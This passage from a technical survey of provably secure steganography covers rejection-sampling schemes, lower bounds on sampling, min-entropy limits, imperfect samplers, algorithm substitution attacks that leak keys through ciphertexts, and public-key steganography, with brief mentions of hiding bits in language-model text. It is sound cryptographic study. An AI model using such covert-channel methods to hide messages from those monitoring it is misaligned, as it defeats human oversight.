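For h = 64, w = 4 and l = 1,000, the bound is about 10⁻¹¹, and it stays below one in a million until Alice has sent about 270,000 documents. For h = 20, w = 4 and l = 100, the bound is 2.3, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds 1. Most of this comes from reusing the labels. The bound for a single document is only 0.0004, so if Alice used a counter, the bounds for a hundred documents would add up to about 0.04, even if she ignored repeats.

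A simple attack works at h = 20, though its advantage is smaller than the bound allows. Suppose a channel has 2²⁰ equally likely documents and the warden submits the same four-bit block repeatedly. Alice then chooses only from the roughly 65,000 documents with the right label, so repeats tend to appear sooner than they would if she sampled from the whole channel. If the warden answers "stegotext" whenever he sees a document twice, his advantage is about 0.07 after 100 documents and about 0.6 after 1,000.

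STL's strength is its accuracy. A document that Alice accepts always decodes correctly, so Bob goes wrong only if she reaches the limit M. This could happen because too few documents have the label she needs or because she is unlucky with her draws. Dedić and colleagues bound the error over l documents, again apart from the PRF, by

l·[2^w·exp(−2^(h−2w−1)) + exp(−M/2^(w+1))]

For h = 20 and w = 4, the first exponential is e^−2048. With M = 1,000, the second is about 3·10⁻¹⁴. On this channel, STL delivers its blocks almost perfectly but has no proof of security, while STF has a proof but makes occasional mistakes.

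### Replacing shared state by private memory

STF doesn't need a separate counter if every document already contains a timestamp or a rising sequence number. The same document then can't occur at two positions, so the PRF never receives the same input at two positions. Alice still has to toss a coin when she draws the same document twice at one position.

On other channels, Dedić and colleagues suggest that Alice keep a private list of every document she has ever drawn and use random bits for any document already on it. Bob needs only the key, so lost or reordered documents no longer affect how he decodes later ones. This method is as secure as using the counter, but the chance of an error somewhere in the message rises from about l·2^(w−h) to l²·2^(w−h), because a draw can now match any earlier one. On the channel with two documents, Alice would soon have both on her list. She would then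 choose documents using only random bits, and Bob would decode random bits instead of the message.

The table compares these options for four bits per document. The error and insecurity values are upper bounds that leave out the contribution of the PRF.

| Scheme | Records needed | Insecurity, h = 20, l = 100 | Any error, h = 20, l = 100 | Insecurity, h = 64, l = 1,000 | Any error, h = 64, l = 1,000 |
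|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STF | Shared counter | 0 | 0.0015 | 0 | 9·10⁻¹⁶ |
| STF with private list | Alice's past draws | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 9·10⁻¹³ |
| STL, M = 1,000 | None | No useful bound | 3·10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹¹ | 3·10⁻¹¹ |

The list grows by about 2^w entries per document sent, so it reaches about 16,000 entries after a thousand documents at w = 4. If the documents are photographs, Alice can save space with a Bloom filter, a compact record that always recognizes a stored item but occasionally reports a new one as already seen. These false reports reduce reliability but not security, since they only make her toss a coin unnecessarily. According to Dedić and colleagues, (h − w − log₂ l)/ln 2 bits per entry are enough to keep the unreliability within twice its former value. In the example with h = 64, that is 72 bits per entry, or about 144 kilobytes in total instead of 16,000 photographs.

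### Deriving the counter from the conversation

Hopper and colleagues derive OneBit's counter from an opening run of ordinary documents, and the same method works for the multi-bit schemes. They call the conversion NoState, and it applies to any stegosystem whose counter values must be unique but need not be consecutive. For a counter of b bits, the starting values are multiples of 2^(b/2), so two messages with different starting values cannot overlap unless one uses more than 2^(b/2) counter values. The opening run has a fixed length, so it adds proportionally more documents to a short message than to a long one. If a single document in the run is lost or altered, Bob gets the wrong starting value and cannot read any of the message.

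Alice can also avoid shared state by randomising the hiddentext instead of the labels. In a second scheme from 2002, Hopper and colleagues have her encrypt the hiddentext so that it looks like random bits, then draw documents until a public labelling gives the bit she wants. If the labelling splits the channel into two equally probable halves, a random bit selects a half at random, and a random document from that half is an ordinary sample. Repeated draws do no harm. But no labelling splits the two postcards evenly, and on richer channels Alice has to use a hash function that gives a nearly even split. Dedić and colleagues estimate the resulting insecurity at √l·2^((w−h)/2) for w bits per document. For h = 64, w = 4 and l = 1,000 this is about 3·10⁻⁸, more than two thousand times the bound for STL.

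*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) combines this scheme with a new kind of code. Its codewords look random to anyone without the key, and the receiver can still decode them after a constant fraction of the bits have changed. Alice encodes the hiddentext with such a code to get the random-looking bits she needs, and Bob can recover the hiddentext without a counter, even if some of the documents are damaged.

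## How many samples must the sender draw?

STF and OneBlock make about 2^w draws to hide w bits in a document, so each additional bit doubles the work of sampling. Dedić and colleagues proved that every black-box scheme faces this exponential growth. For any scheme that hides w bits per document, there is a channel on which the sender needs on average at least

(2^w/e)·(½ − unreliability − security term)

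draws per document, where e is about 2.718. The security term is roughly the scheme's insecurity. If it and the unreliability are both negligible, the bound is 2^w/(2e), or about 47 draws at w = 8, where STF makes 256. In terms of rate the gap is small: with the same number of draws, a better scheme could gain at most log₂(2e) bits per document, which is less than 2.5.

The bound applies to both public-key and shared-secret-key schemes. It assumes that the hiddentext is uniformly random, because Alice could compress a predictable one and send fewer bits. Here w is the number of hiddentext bits before any error-correcting code adds redundancy.

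### Counting the stegotexts within reach

The proof uses simple channels. At each position, the next document is equally likely to be any of 2^h documents, called the channel's support, which form a small part of an alphabet of S documents. For example, the alphabet might contain every image file of a certain size, and the support might be the files that look like Alice's photographs. Alice knows S and h, but she can find members of the support only by sampling. The theorem requires 2^h to be smaller than S because, if the support were the whole alphabet, she could pick documents at random without using the oracle.

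Suppose that Alice sends only documents she has drawn. We can treat the oracle's draws as if they were all made in advance and written down in one list per position, since this changes nothing for Alice. Sending the third document on the first list and the fifth on the second then takes eight draws. If she can make at most B draws for l documents, the stegotexts she can send correspond to the sequences of l positive whole numbers that add up to at most B. With two documents and four draws there are six: (1,1), (1,2), (2,1), (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1). In general there are "B choose l", the number of ways to pick l things out of B.

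Bob decodes each stegotext to a single hiddentext, and there are 2^(lw) hiddentexts. The fraction that Alice can send within her budget is therefore at most

(B choose l)/2^(lw) < (eB/(l·2^w))^l

If each of two documents carries two bits, four draws in total are enough to encode at most six of the 16 possible hiddentexts. For a 128-bit hiddentext in 16 documents, 753 draws, or about 47 per document, are enough for fewer than one hiddentext in 65,000.

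The factor e arises because Alice may draw more samples for some documents than for others. If she had to draw the same number for each, she could reach only (B/l)^l stegotexts. The count holds for any key and any decoding algorithm, regardless of running time, so a longer key or a cleverer code would not help.

### Sending a document without drawing it

Alice could save draws by making up a document that decodes to the right bits. But she doesn't know the support. If she has seen q different documents at some position, the other 2^h − q members of the support could be anywhere among the remaining S − q documents, so a document she makes up belongs to the support with probability

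(2^h − q)/(S − q) ≤ 2^h/S

If the alphabet has a million documents and the support has a thousand, a document Alice hasn't drawn lies in the support with probability at most one in a thousand. A warden who can recognise the support catches her whenever she sends a document outside it, and never accuses an honest sender. So if the scheme's insecurity is ε, Alice can send a document she hasn't drawn with probability at most Rε, where R = S/(S − 2^h), S is the size of the alphabet and 2^h is the size of the support. In this example R is about 1.001.

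Alice can get by with B draws only if the hiddentext is within reach, she makes up a document, or Bob decodes wrongly. Therefore

Pr[at most B draws] ≤ (eB/(l·2^w))^l + unreliability + Rε

Summing this over all budgets B gives the bound on the average. The ½ in the formula comes from the sum for a single document. For l documents it can be replaced by 1 − 1/(l + 1), so for long hiddentexts the bound approaches 2^w/e, or about 94 draws at w = 8. Dedić and colleagues suspected that part of the gap between their bound and the number of draws their schemes need arose because the bound was not tight.

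### A support that an efficient warden can check

This argument needs a warden who can recognise the support efficiently, because the definition of security covers only efficient wardens. If the support were a truly random set, the warden would need a list of all its members, which is far too long when h is large. Dedić and colleagues therefore generate the support from a short random seed. The definition allows the warden's program to contain a description of the channel, so they give the seed to the warden but not to Alice or Bob.

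Their method adapts a construction by the cryptographers Goldreich, Goldwasser and Nussboim. It uses a binary tree with one leaf for every document in the alphabet. Each node holds the number of documents below it that belong to the support, so the root holds exactly 2^h. A PRF keyed with the seed splits each node's number between its two children, with the probabilities that a truly random set would give. Nobody has to store the tree, because anyone with the seed can compute the nodes along a single path. To test whether a document is in the support, the warden follows the path to its leaf, which holds 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. For an alphabet of 2¹⁰⁰ documents, this takes 100 steps.

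The sampling oracle walks down the same tree, but uses truly random bits to choose each branch with probability proportional to the number in that child. Suppose the alphabet has eight documents, four of which are in the support. If three of the four lie in the left half, the oracle goes left with probability 3/4. If two of those three lie in the next branch, it goes there with probability 2/3, and then picks one of the two with probability 1/2. The product is 1/4, and every other member of the support also has probability 1/4, so the draw is uniform over the support, as required.

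Alice can't tell this channel from one with truly random supports. If she made up documents noticeably more often on one than on the other, a program could break the PRF by running her encoder and watching what it sends. Using the PRF in place of true randomness adds about R + 1 times the PRF's insecurity to the security term.

The support must contain exactly 2^h documents. A simpler construction would use the PRF to include each document independently with probability 2^h/S. In the small example, each of the eight documents would be included with probability 1/2, so 36 per cent of the supports would have fewer than the required four documents, and one in 256 would be empty. Such shortfalls are rarer with a larger alphabet, but the alphabet is fixed and the conversation can go on indefinitely, so one would eventually occur.

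A scheme designed for min-entropy h need not work on a channel with less, so its failure there would prove nothing. The draws must therefore be truly random, because the channel would have no real min-entropy if the seed determined them too.

### Points on a secret curve

Hopper and colleagues proved a similar bound with a more concrete channel. They consider schemes that encode the hiddentext in blocks of w bits and make at most t draws for each block. Such a scheme can hide only about log₂(t) bits per block. For a random block,

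insecurity + unreliability ≥ 1 − t/2^w − 2^−k

With w = 8 and t = 128, the two add up to at least about ½, so the scheme is easy to detect, often fails, or has both problems to some degree.

Every document in their channel is a point (x, y) on a secret polynomial, with a new polynomial for each history. The oracle picks x at random and computes y, using arithmetic in which both are strings of k bits. If the polynomial has degree t, then t points reveal nothing about its value anywhere else, whereas t + 1 points determine it completely. (The article gives the degree as t + 1, but its warden draws only t + 1 points, which is one too few for that degree.)

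A straight line illustrates the case t = 1. Let the secret line be y = 3x + 2 modulo 7, where only the remainder after division by 7 counts. Alice wants to hide one random bit and may draw one point. She gets (1, 5). Half the time this point decodes to the wrong bit, and she must either send it anyway or make up another. If she chooses x = 2, every y from 0 to 6 is still possible, so she guesses the correct value, 1, with probability 1/7. The warden draws a second point, say (4, 0), works out the line, and can check anything Alice sends. With 128-bit strings instead of remainders modulo 7, Alice's chance of guessing correctly would be 2^−128.

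The warden needs only one more draw than Alice. This bound is stronger than Dedić and colleagues' by a factor of 2e in the number of draws, but theirs also covers schemes in which Alice plans several blocks together or varies the number of draws.

### The limit set by min-entropy

Drawing more samples doesn't help once w reaches the min-entropy of the documents sent. Suppose Alice tries to hide two bits in every reply on the channel where half the replies are "OK" and the min-entropy is 1 bit. For any given key, "OK" can stand for only one of the four hiddentexts. For Bob to decode correctly, "OK" can make up at most a quarter of her replies, averaged over the four hiddentexts, so at least one hiddentext must produce it no more than a quarter of the time. The warden can detect this by submitting each hiddentext repeatedly and counting how often "OK" comes up.

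Hopper and colleagues use this argument to show that a blockwise scheme can't reliably hide more bits than the min-entropy h of the block. Their warden needs a number of queries that grows roughly as 2^(3h). That is affordable because the limit on sampling already applies: if h is less than w and w is at most log₂(t), then 2^h is smaller than the number of draws Alice makes. Together the two limits give

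w ≤ min(log₂(t), h)

On a channel of rich photographs, the number of draws limits how much the sender can hide, and a million draws allow about 20 bits. On the postcard channel, the limit is the min-entropy, 0.152 bits per card. The scheme that hides four bits in 132 cards could hide at most five times as many, and would need about a million draws of 132 cards each to do so.

Natural language is often as predictable as the postcards. *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (Perry, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that begins "At the museum I saw a Tyrannosaurus", where the next word is almost certainly "Rex". *Meteor* (Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues) lists the min-entropy requirements of earlier schemes and the lack of samplers for realistic channels as the two main obstacles to using those schemes in practice.

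The min-entropy limit applies to schemes that hide the same number of bits in every block. If "OK" carried one bit and each of the 2²⁰ longer replies carried 21, Alice would send an average of 11 bits per reply, which is the channel's Shannon entropy. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (Pang and Bai, 2025) comes close to the Shannon entropy with language models that return one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses a program that accepts a seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices.

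Alice lists up to 2^N possible beginnings of the hiddentext, draws one token for each with a seed derived from the key, and sends the token for the true one. Bob repeats all the draws and crosses out every candidate whose token differs from the one he received. When the list gets short, they both replace each remaining candidate with two longer ones, one with a 0 added and one with a 1. With Mistral, this hid 0.90 bits per token, against a Shannon entropy of 0.99. The number of draws still grows exponentially with N, and Bob has to make them too, with the same seeds as Alice, which a black-box scheme does not allow because Bob has no access to the channel and Alice has no control over the oracle's randomness.

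### The price of a draw

The table gives the average number of samples STF draws at different rates, alongside the lower bound for negligible insecurity and unreliability. The last two columns are for a hiddentext of 128 bits.

| Hidden bits per document | Draws per document | Lower bound | Draws per hidden bit | Documents sent | Total draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 128 | 256 |
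| 2 | 4 | 0.7 | 2 | 64 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.9 | 4 | 32 | 512 |
| 8 | 256 | 47 | 32 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 12,055 | 4,096 | 8 | 524,288 |

The lower bound is trivial for one and two bits per document, because Alice has to draw at least one document anyway. Sending two bits per document instead of one halves the number of documents without increasing the total number of draws. Beyond that, sending fewer documents requires many more draws. Going from 32 documents to 16 multiplies the number of draws by eight, and going from 16 to eight multiplies it by another 128.

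How much the number of draws matters depends on how long each one takes. In the 2005 version of their paper, Dedić and colleagues expected sampling to take most of the running time of any real implementation, since evaluating the PRF is quick. Hopper and colleagues mention a video camera pointed at a complex scene, or a person, as possible oracles. If Alice takes a photograph every ten seconds, she needs 43 minutes to hide 128 bits in 64 photographs, more than 11 hours to hide them in 16, and two months without a break to hide them in eight.

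Sampling is harder for written text. To hide four bits per sentence, Anderson's letter writer would need an average of 16 independent versions of each sentence, or 256 to hide eight bits. Each version would have to be something she might naturally have written at that point.

Perry and colleagues automate rejection sampling with a language model, and each draw is a whole generated text. Their program converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, hashes the list to a few bits, and generates a new text if those bits don't match the message. This costs less than one cent per hidden byte on average. At that price, a sender can afford to hide slightly more bits in each text, but each additional bit doubles the average number of draws and therefore the cost per text.

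### Which assumption has to go

To do better, Alice has to know more about the channel than its min-entropy and what she can learn from samples alone. For example, if she knows that her documents are points on a secret polynomial of degree t, she can draw t + 1 points, solve for the polynomial, and then use 128 encrypted bits as x and compute the matching y. With t = 100, she hides 128 bits in one document after 101 draws, where rejection sampling would need about 2¹²⁸. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2016), in *Hard Communication Channels for Steganography*, point out that every channel in the two lower-bound proofs has an efficient scheme of its own. A black-box scheme needs exponentially many samples because it has to work on all of these channels.

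In the proof by Dedić and colleagues, each position has its own support, so a document that Alice rejects at one position is useless at the next. If she knew only that her photographs didn't depend on the ones she had already sent, she could keep the rejects and try them again with the new labels. For 16 photographs at eight bits each, she would need about 900 draws instead of 4,096.

But Berndt and Liśkiewicz describe a channel that is hard even for schemes designed for it. The first document is the public key of a digital signature scheme, and every later document is a random message with a valid signature. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but producing one requires the secret signing key, which is the only thing about the channel that Alice doesn't know. By the counting argument, a scheme with a high rate would have to send signed messages that Alice had never drawn, so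 it would have to forge signatures. Therefore, if one-way functions exist, no efficient scheme on this channel can be secure and reliable with a rate that grows faster than the logarithm of k.

*Grey-box steganography* (Liskiewicz, Reischuk and Wölfel, 2013) studies senders who start with partial knowledge. Alice knows the general type of channel, uses samples to learn the details, and then modifies a document or builds a new one. In the easiest of the paper's three examples, certain bits of every document have fixed values. Suppose that documents have 1,000 bits, half of them fixed and half random. After 30 draws, Alice can tell which bits are fixed, with less than one chance in a million of mistaking a random bit for a fixed one. She can then write 500 encrypted bits into the remaining positions of each document, and Bob can read them if he has learned the same positions from ordinary documents.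 The other two examples are channels described by decision trees and channels described by more general logical formulas, and the latter are probably hard to learn. Alice needs the fewest samples when she knows the probability of every document, because she can then compute a suitable document directly instead of drawing until she finds one.

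## What has to be assumed for any of this to work?

The schemes described so far rely on four assumptions: one-way functions exist, Alice can sample from the channel, the channel has enough min-entropy, and the PRF stays secure even against an attacker who can also sample from the channel. A cleverer scheme might do without some of them.

Steganography requires a channel with min-entropy, because a sender who has no choice of document cannot hide a message in that choice. Some channels provide min-entropy only for a limited time. Hopper and colleagues note that their theorems extend to these channels, with a limit on the total number of bits the sender can hide.

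The premise about the PRF matters too, at least in extreme cases. Suppose a correspondent who is shown a list of documents and the bits they are meant to carry always replies with a key that produces those bits, or with "none" if no such key exists. The warden could have Alice encode a hiddentext of its choice, put her documents and the matching bits into a history, and sample the reply. The reply would be a working key if the documents were stegotext, and almost certainly "none" if they were covertext and the list contained many more bits than a key.

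Berndt describes two assumptions that would each exclude such channels. The first is that an efficient program can simulate the sampling oracle, so access to it gives an attacker no new power. The second is only that the PRF withstands attackers who have this access. He prefers the second because researchers do not usually assume that a program can sample from the set of all photographs or videos, whereas nobody expects access to photographs to break a PRF.

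### Why steganography needs one-way functions

Hopper and colleagues proved that one-way functions are necessary even for a much weaker kind of security, against known-hiddentext attacks. In such an attack, the warden sees a history, a randomly chosen hiddentext and a single sequence of documents, and must decide whether the documents encode that hiddentext or are covertext.

The proof compares the actual entropy of a program's output with its apparent entropy. A PRG that stretches a 128-bit seed to 1,000 bits has at most 128 bits of entropy, but efficient observers cannot tell its output from a string with 1,000 bits of entropy. A false entropy generator is a program with such a gap, even a small one. Efficient observers cannot distinguish its output from that of another efficient program whose Shannon entropy is noticeably higher. Johan Håstad and colleagues had already shown how to turn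 any false entropy generator into a PRG, so the proof only has to show that every secure stegosystem contains one.

Let the key have k random bits and the hiddentext m have k² random bits, and compare two pairs:

- real pair: the stegotext that encodes m, together with m
- fake pair: covertext of the same length, together with m

If the stegosystem is secure, no efficient observer can tell the real pair from the fake one. Suppose first that stegotext and covertext both have E bits of entropy. In the fake pair, m is unrelated to the documents, so the total entropy is E + k² bits. In the real pair, anyone who has the documents needs only the key to work out m, apart from rare decoding errors. m therefore adds at most k bits, and the total is at most E + k. For k = 128, the real pair appears to have at least 16,256 more bits of entropy than it does. A program that draws a key and a hiddentext,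 runs Alice's encoder and outputs the real pair is therefore a false entropy generator.

The proof is even shorter if stegotext and covertext have noticeably different entropies, because the one with less entropy is already computationally indistinguishable from the one with more. The main argument requires the hiddentext to be longer than the key, so it does not apply to schemes that use a fresh key bit for every hidden bit.

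Together with the rejection-sampling schemes, this shows that secure stegosystems exist if and only if one-way functions exist, relative to a sampling oracle for the channel. The oracle matters because the false entropy generator contains Alice's encoder, which needs samples from the channel. If a program can generate them, the result is an ordinary one-way function, but if they come from a camera in the street, computing the function requires the camera. Berndt quotes a textbook by Jessica Fridrich that states the equivalence without mentioning the oracle.

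Berndt also finds two faults in the proof. First, a false entropy generator has to be a fixed function of its random input, but the oracle adds randomness of its own. He suggests avoiding this by building a randomised cryptographic tool instead. Second, the definition of a stegosystem limits the warden's running time but not Alice's, so the program built from her encoder may not be efficient. The proof has to require an efficient encoder.

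That requirement is essential. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2016), in *Provable Secure Universal Steganography of Optimal Rate*, constructed a stegosystem that is secure without any unproven assumption about one-way functions, provided Alice and Bob may compute for far longer than the warden. Alice and Bob stretch their key into the complete table of a function, using a generator that Oded Goldreich and Hugo Krawczyk had proved to exist. Producing the table takes about 2^(2^n) steps for documents of n bits, or about 2¹⁰²⁴ steps for ten-bit documents. Nobody could run this scheme, but it refutes the claim that secure steganography always implies that one-way functions exist.

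Unlimited computing time does not reduce the number of samples needed, however. The lower bound of Dedić and colleagues used a PRF to let the warden check whether a document belongs to the channel. Berndt removes the need for a PRF by constructing a channel that the warden can check by sampling. Normal documents come from a random half of all n-bit strings. To test a document, the warden samples after a history made of a string of ones followed by the document. The result begins with 1 if the document is normal and with 0 if it isn't. Alice cannot run this test because she may sample only after the history of her own conversation. On such channels, any black-box scheme needs exponentially many samples in the number of hidden bits per document.

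### Every secure stegosystem contains a sampler

Any secure stegosystem that works without a sampling oracle can itself be used as a sampler for the channel. To draw a document after any history, we run the encoder with a random key and a random hiddentext and keep the first document it outputs. An efficient program that could tell this document from a normal one could also detect the stegosystem. Running the encoder again with a new key gives a second, independent candidate for the same place in the conversation.

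Hopper and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants a stegosystem for a particular channel can concentrate on writing a good sampling program. Any secure design would include one anyway, and rejection sampling can turn it into a stegosystem.

### What an imperfect oracle costs

The oracle's draws must be independent and follow the same history, and the distribution must not drift between them. Suppose a friend picks Alice's postcards, nine beaches for every mountain. When she rejects a card and asks for another, the friend helpfully offers the other picture. In OneBit, she sends her first card half the time and her second card half the time, so

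Pr[Alice sends a beach] = ½·0.9 + ½·0.1 = 0.5

Half her cards now show mountains instead of a tenth, so a warden who answers "stegotext" whenever he sees a mountain has an advantage of 0.4 from a single card. A stronger PRF would not help, because the problem comes entirely from the second draw.

The other two requirements are hard to meet with a camera. If Alice takes 16 photographs at ten-second intervals to hide four bits, the last shows the street two and a half minutes after the first. By then the light and the traffic have changed, and a clock in the picture would show how long she waited.

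### Samplers that forget the beginning

Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich (2006), in *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling*, analyzed steganography with a sampler that sees only the last α documents of the history. They knew of no natural channel that anyone could sample after an arbitrary history, though language models have since become a candidate sampler for text.

They call a channel α-memoryless if no efficient observer can tell a genuine sequence from one whose last document came from the forgetful sampler. They prove that rejection sampling with a forgetful sampler is secure if and only if the channel is α-memoryless. The theorem applies when the hiddentext is encrypted, the labelling is public, and each document carries one bit. It also assumes that the warden can only request conversations from their beginning, because a scheme that could convincingly continue any history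 would be a full sampler.

For l documents, the insecurity is at most the sum of three terms:

- the insecurity of the encryption
- l times the best advantage in recognising a forgetful draw
- l times the bias of the labelling

If an observer can recognise a forgetful draw with an advantage of one in a million, a thousand documents add at most 0.001 to the observer's advantage in detecting the scheme. The scheme also reproduces its sampler's distribution, so any program that can distinguish that distribution from the real channel can detect the scheme.

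The case α = 0 leads to a usable method. Alice takes several nearly identical photographs of a still scene and divides each into tiles of 8 × 8 pixels. For each position, she picks a tile with the right label from one of the photographs, then sends the composite. A picture of 4,000 × 3,000 pixels has 187,500 tiles, so it could carry that many encrypted bits if every tile varied enough. The method is secure only if the tiles vary independently. A passing cloud would darken many of them together, and a composite that mixed light and dark tiles would look wrong.

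Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich also constructed a channel on which steganography is easy to detect if the sampler's history omits even one document. In the simplest version, each document contains a random number and a digital signature on that number and the previous document's number. A sampler without access to the previous document must guess its number before signing. With 128-bit numbers, the guess is almost always wrong, and the warden sees an invalid signature.

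For larger α, each signature covers the current number and the α before it, so a sampler that remembers α − 1 documents lacks exactly one number. The earlier signatures also depend on that number and might reveal it. To prevent this, the channel first combines the numbers with a hash function, chosen so that the documents the sampler can see contain no information about the missing one.

Even with a collection of q genuine conversations, Alice can only repeat them, because producing a new one would require forging a signature or solving the discrete logarithm problem, a standard hard problem in cryptography. The warden asks for q + 1 stegotexts, looks for repeats and invalid signatures, and catches her almost every time. The authors call this channel pathological, and on most real channels a forgetful sampler would presumably take longer to detect. But ordinary text also refers back over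 long distances, for instance to a name mentioned many pages earlier.

### Hard channels

The rate can be low even when all four assumptions hold. On the channel of signed messages in *Hard Communication Channels for Steganography*, for example, a scheme with a high rate would have to forge signatures.

Berndt and Liśkiewicz strengthen this result with a function due to Leonid Levin, which is one-way if any one-way function exists. A signature scheme built from it is secure exactly when one-way functions exist. A secure, reliable and efficient steganographic scheme with a high rate on the corresponding signature channel would therefore imply that one-way functions do not exist. On a channel of uniformly random strings, however, such a scheme exists if and only if one-way functions do. Berndt and Liśkiewicz conclude that "steganography is cryptography" is not true in general. The rejection-sampling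 schemes still work on the signature channel at low rates.

Another example, besides signatures, is a channel whose first document describes a logical formula and whose later documents are each a random assignment of true and false to its variables that satisfies it. Such formulas can express the condition that a signature is valid, so producing new satisfying assignments from old ones is at least as hard as forging a signature.

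### A channel that meets every premise

Encryption software that uses fresh random bits is an almost ideal channel, because Alice can rerun it on the same plaintext as often as she likes. The runs are independent, the distribution stays the same, and the program's design determines the min-entropy. Anyone can run the program, so access to the channel cannot help an attacker break the PRF. Ciphertexts are unsurprising when they come from encryption software, though Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich had set such channels aside because ciphertexts tend to arouse suspicion.

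An algorithm substitution attack replaces an honest program with a doctored one that secretly leaks information. In *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective*, Berndt and Liśkiewicz prove that these attacks are steganography. The user's secret corresponds to the hiddentext, the attacker's key to the key that Alice and Bob share, and the ciphertexts to the documents. The warden corresponds to a watchdog, a program that tests the software for tampering. The watchdog may choose the user's key, the plaintexts and even the secret to be leaked.

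The correspondence between stegosystems and attacks on encryption is exact on a channel where a conversation consists of an encryption key, then l plaintexts, then their ciphertexts. Any stegosystem for this channel yields an attack. The doctored encryption program runs Alice's encoder and encrypts the current plaintext again whenever the encoder needs a sample. The decoder must tolerate a change of history partway through, because users encrypt different plaintexts. Conversely, any attack yields a stegosystem. Alice sends an honestly chosen key and l honestly chosen plaintexts, followed by l ciphertexts from the doctored program, 2l + 1 documents in all. In both directions, the new scheme is no easier to detect than the old one.

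Results about steganography therefore also apply to attacks that leak a user's key through ciphertexts. Such an attack can use rejection sampling without a counter, whose insecurity bound grows with n⁴·2^−h for an n-bit secret and ciphertexts with h bits of min-entropy. For a 128-bit key, this term is 2^−100, up to a constant factor, when h is 128. When h is 32, it is 1/16, which gives the attacker little assurance of going undetected.

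Attackers cannot subvert a deterministic algorithm undetected, because each input has only one correct output and the channel therefore has no min-entropy. The watchdog can run the honest program on the same input and compare the results. For the same reason, attackers cannot subvert signature schemes in which every message has exactly one valid signature, provided that the doctored program must always produce valid signatures. Giuseppe Ateniese and colleagues had proved this separately, and Berndt and Liśkiewicz derive it from the steganographic result.

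The limit on the rate also applies here. A universal attack, one that works on any encryption program without knowledge of its internals, can leak only on the order of log k bits per ciphertext. The proof adds a digital signature to every ciphertext, so the doctored program can only pass on ciphertexts that the honest program produces. An attacker who knows the design of a particular program can sometimes leak much more. For example, if every ciphertext begins with 128 random bits, the doctored program can replace them with an encrypted copy of a 128-bit key and leak the whole key in a single ciphertext.

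## Can a sender hide a message knowing only the receiver's public key?

The schemes described so far require Alice and Bob to agree on a secret key before the warden begins watching. Ordinary encryption can avoid this requirement if Bob publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to him and keeps secret the key that decrypts them. Anderson and Petitcolas had already described a steganographic version and argued informally that it was secure. In 2004, von Ahn and Hopper's *Public-Key Steganography* gave a definition, a construction and a proof. The security can only be computational, because a warden with unlimited computing power could work out Bob's secret key from his public one.

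Without a shared key, Alice and Bob cannot share a secret labelling of the documents. Von Ahn and Hopper therefore make the labelling public and rely on encryption for secrecy. Alice encrypts her hiddentext with Bob's public key and hides the ciphertext, much as the second scheme from 2002 did with a shared key. The warden can apply the public labelling to Alice's documents and read every bit, but he learns nothing if the bits from ordinary documents and the ciphertext both look like fair coin tosses.

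### Encoding and decoding

Let f be the public function that assigns each document a bit. To send a hiddentext m after a history H, Alice proceeds as follows:

1. She encrypts m with Bob's public key, which gives a ciphertext of l bits c₁, c₂, …, c_l.
2. For the bit c_i, she draws a document x from the channel, given H.
3. If f(x) = c_i, she sends x. Otherwise she discards it and draws again. After k + 1 draws she gives up and sends the last one.
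4. She adds the document she sent to H and goes on to the next bit.

Bob applies f to each of the l documents and decrypts the result with his secret key. He doesn't need samples or a counter. If f splits the channel evenly, Alice makes about two draws per document. For k = 128, she gives up on a document with probability 2^−129, so Bob's bits are almost always correct.

The definition uses the chosen-hiddentext game with a single reply, except that the warden also receives Bob's public key. One reply is enough because the warden can run Alice's encoder himself as often as he likes.

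### How much a biased function gives away

Suppose that f gives a normal document the label 0 with probability ½ + δ, where δ is the bias of f. If Alice hides a truly random bit, she is equally likely to look for either label, so the document she sends has the label 0 with probability ½ instead of ½ + δ. The relative probabilities of documents with the same label don't change. No test on this one document can therefore have an advantage above δ. The limit on draws doesn't raise this bound, since a document that Alice sends after giving up is closer to an ordinary sample.

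For l documents, the bound follows from replacing the channel's documents with the output of Alice's encoder one at a time. The first sequence comes entirely from the channel. In the second, the encoder produces the first document and the channel produces the rest. In the third, the encoder produces the first two, and so on until it produces all l. If the bias is at most δ after every history, each replacement shifts the distribution by at most δ, so l replacements shift it by at most l·δ.

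The full version of von Ahn and Hopper's paper states the bound for each sequence of documents separately and omits the proof. That bound is too weak on its own, because small differences on a huge number of sequences could add up to a large advantage. The step-by-step argument covers all sequences together.

Alice hides a ciphertext rather than random bits, so the encryption scheme's insecurity has to be added. Let W be a warden and A a program that tries to tell Bob's ciphertexts from random bits. A gives W the public key, submits the hiddentext that W picks, and receives a string that is either its encryption or random. It hides this string using steps 2 to 4, shows W the documents, and copies W's verdict. If the string is a ciphertext, W sees exactly what Alice would send. If it is random, W sees something within l·δ of covertext. Therefore

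insecurity of the stegosystem (time t) ≤ insecurity of the encryption (time t + T) + l·δ

where T is the time it takes to hide the string.

For example, suppose a 128-bit hiddentext becomes a 384-bit ciphertext, as it can with the elliptic-curve schemes described below. If δ is 2^−40, then l·δ is about 3.5·10⁻¹⁰. If the encryption's insecurity is also at most 2^−40, the total stays below 4·10⁻¹⁰.

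If δ is 0.01 instead, the bound is 3.84, which guarantees nothing. A warden who counts labels has a serious advantage of about 0.16, because about 196 of 384 normal documents have the label 0, compared with about 192 of Alice's. Dedić and colleagues note that on a channel where every document has the same distribution, the shift is at least roughly √l·δ. A better proof could therefore tighten the l·δ bound, but not below roughly √l·δ on such a channel, so a biased function would still be unsafe.

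### Where a nearly unbiased function comes from

No single function f works on every channel. Alice cannot send a 1 on a channel where f gives every document the label 0, even if that channel has plenty of min-entropy. The designer therefore picks f at random from a family and publishes it, for instance in Bob's public key.

A simple family uses a random seed Y as long as a document. The label of x is 0 if x and Y both have a 1 in an even number of positions, and 1 otherwise. Any two different documents then have the same label for exactly half of all seeds, which makes this a universal family of hash functions. To find the typical bias, let p_i be the probability of the ith document, and let s_i be +1 if its label is 0 and −1 if its label is 1. Then

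δ = ½·|Σ p_i·s_i|

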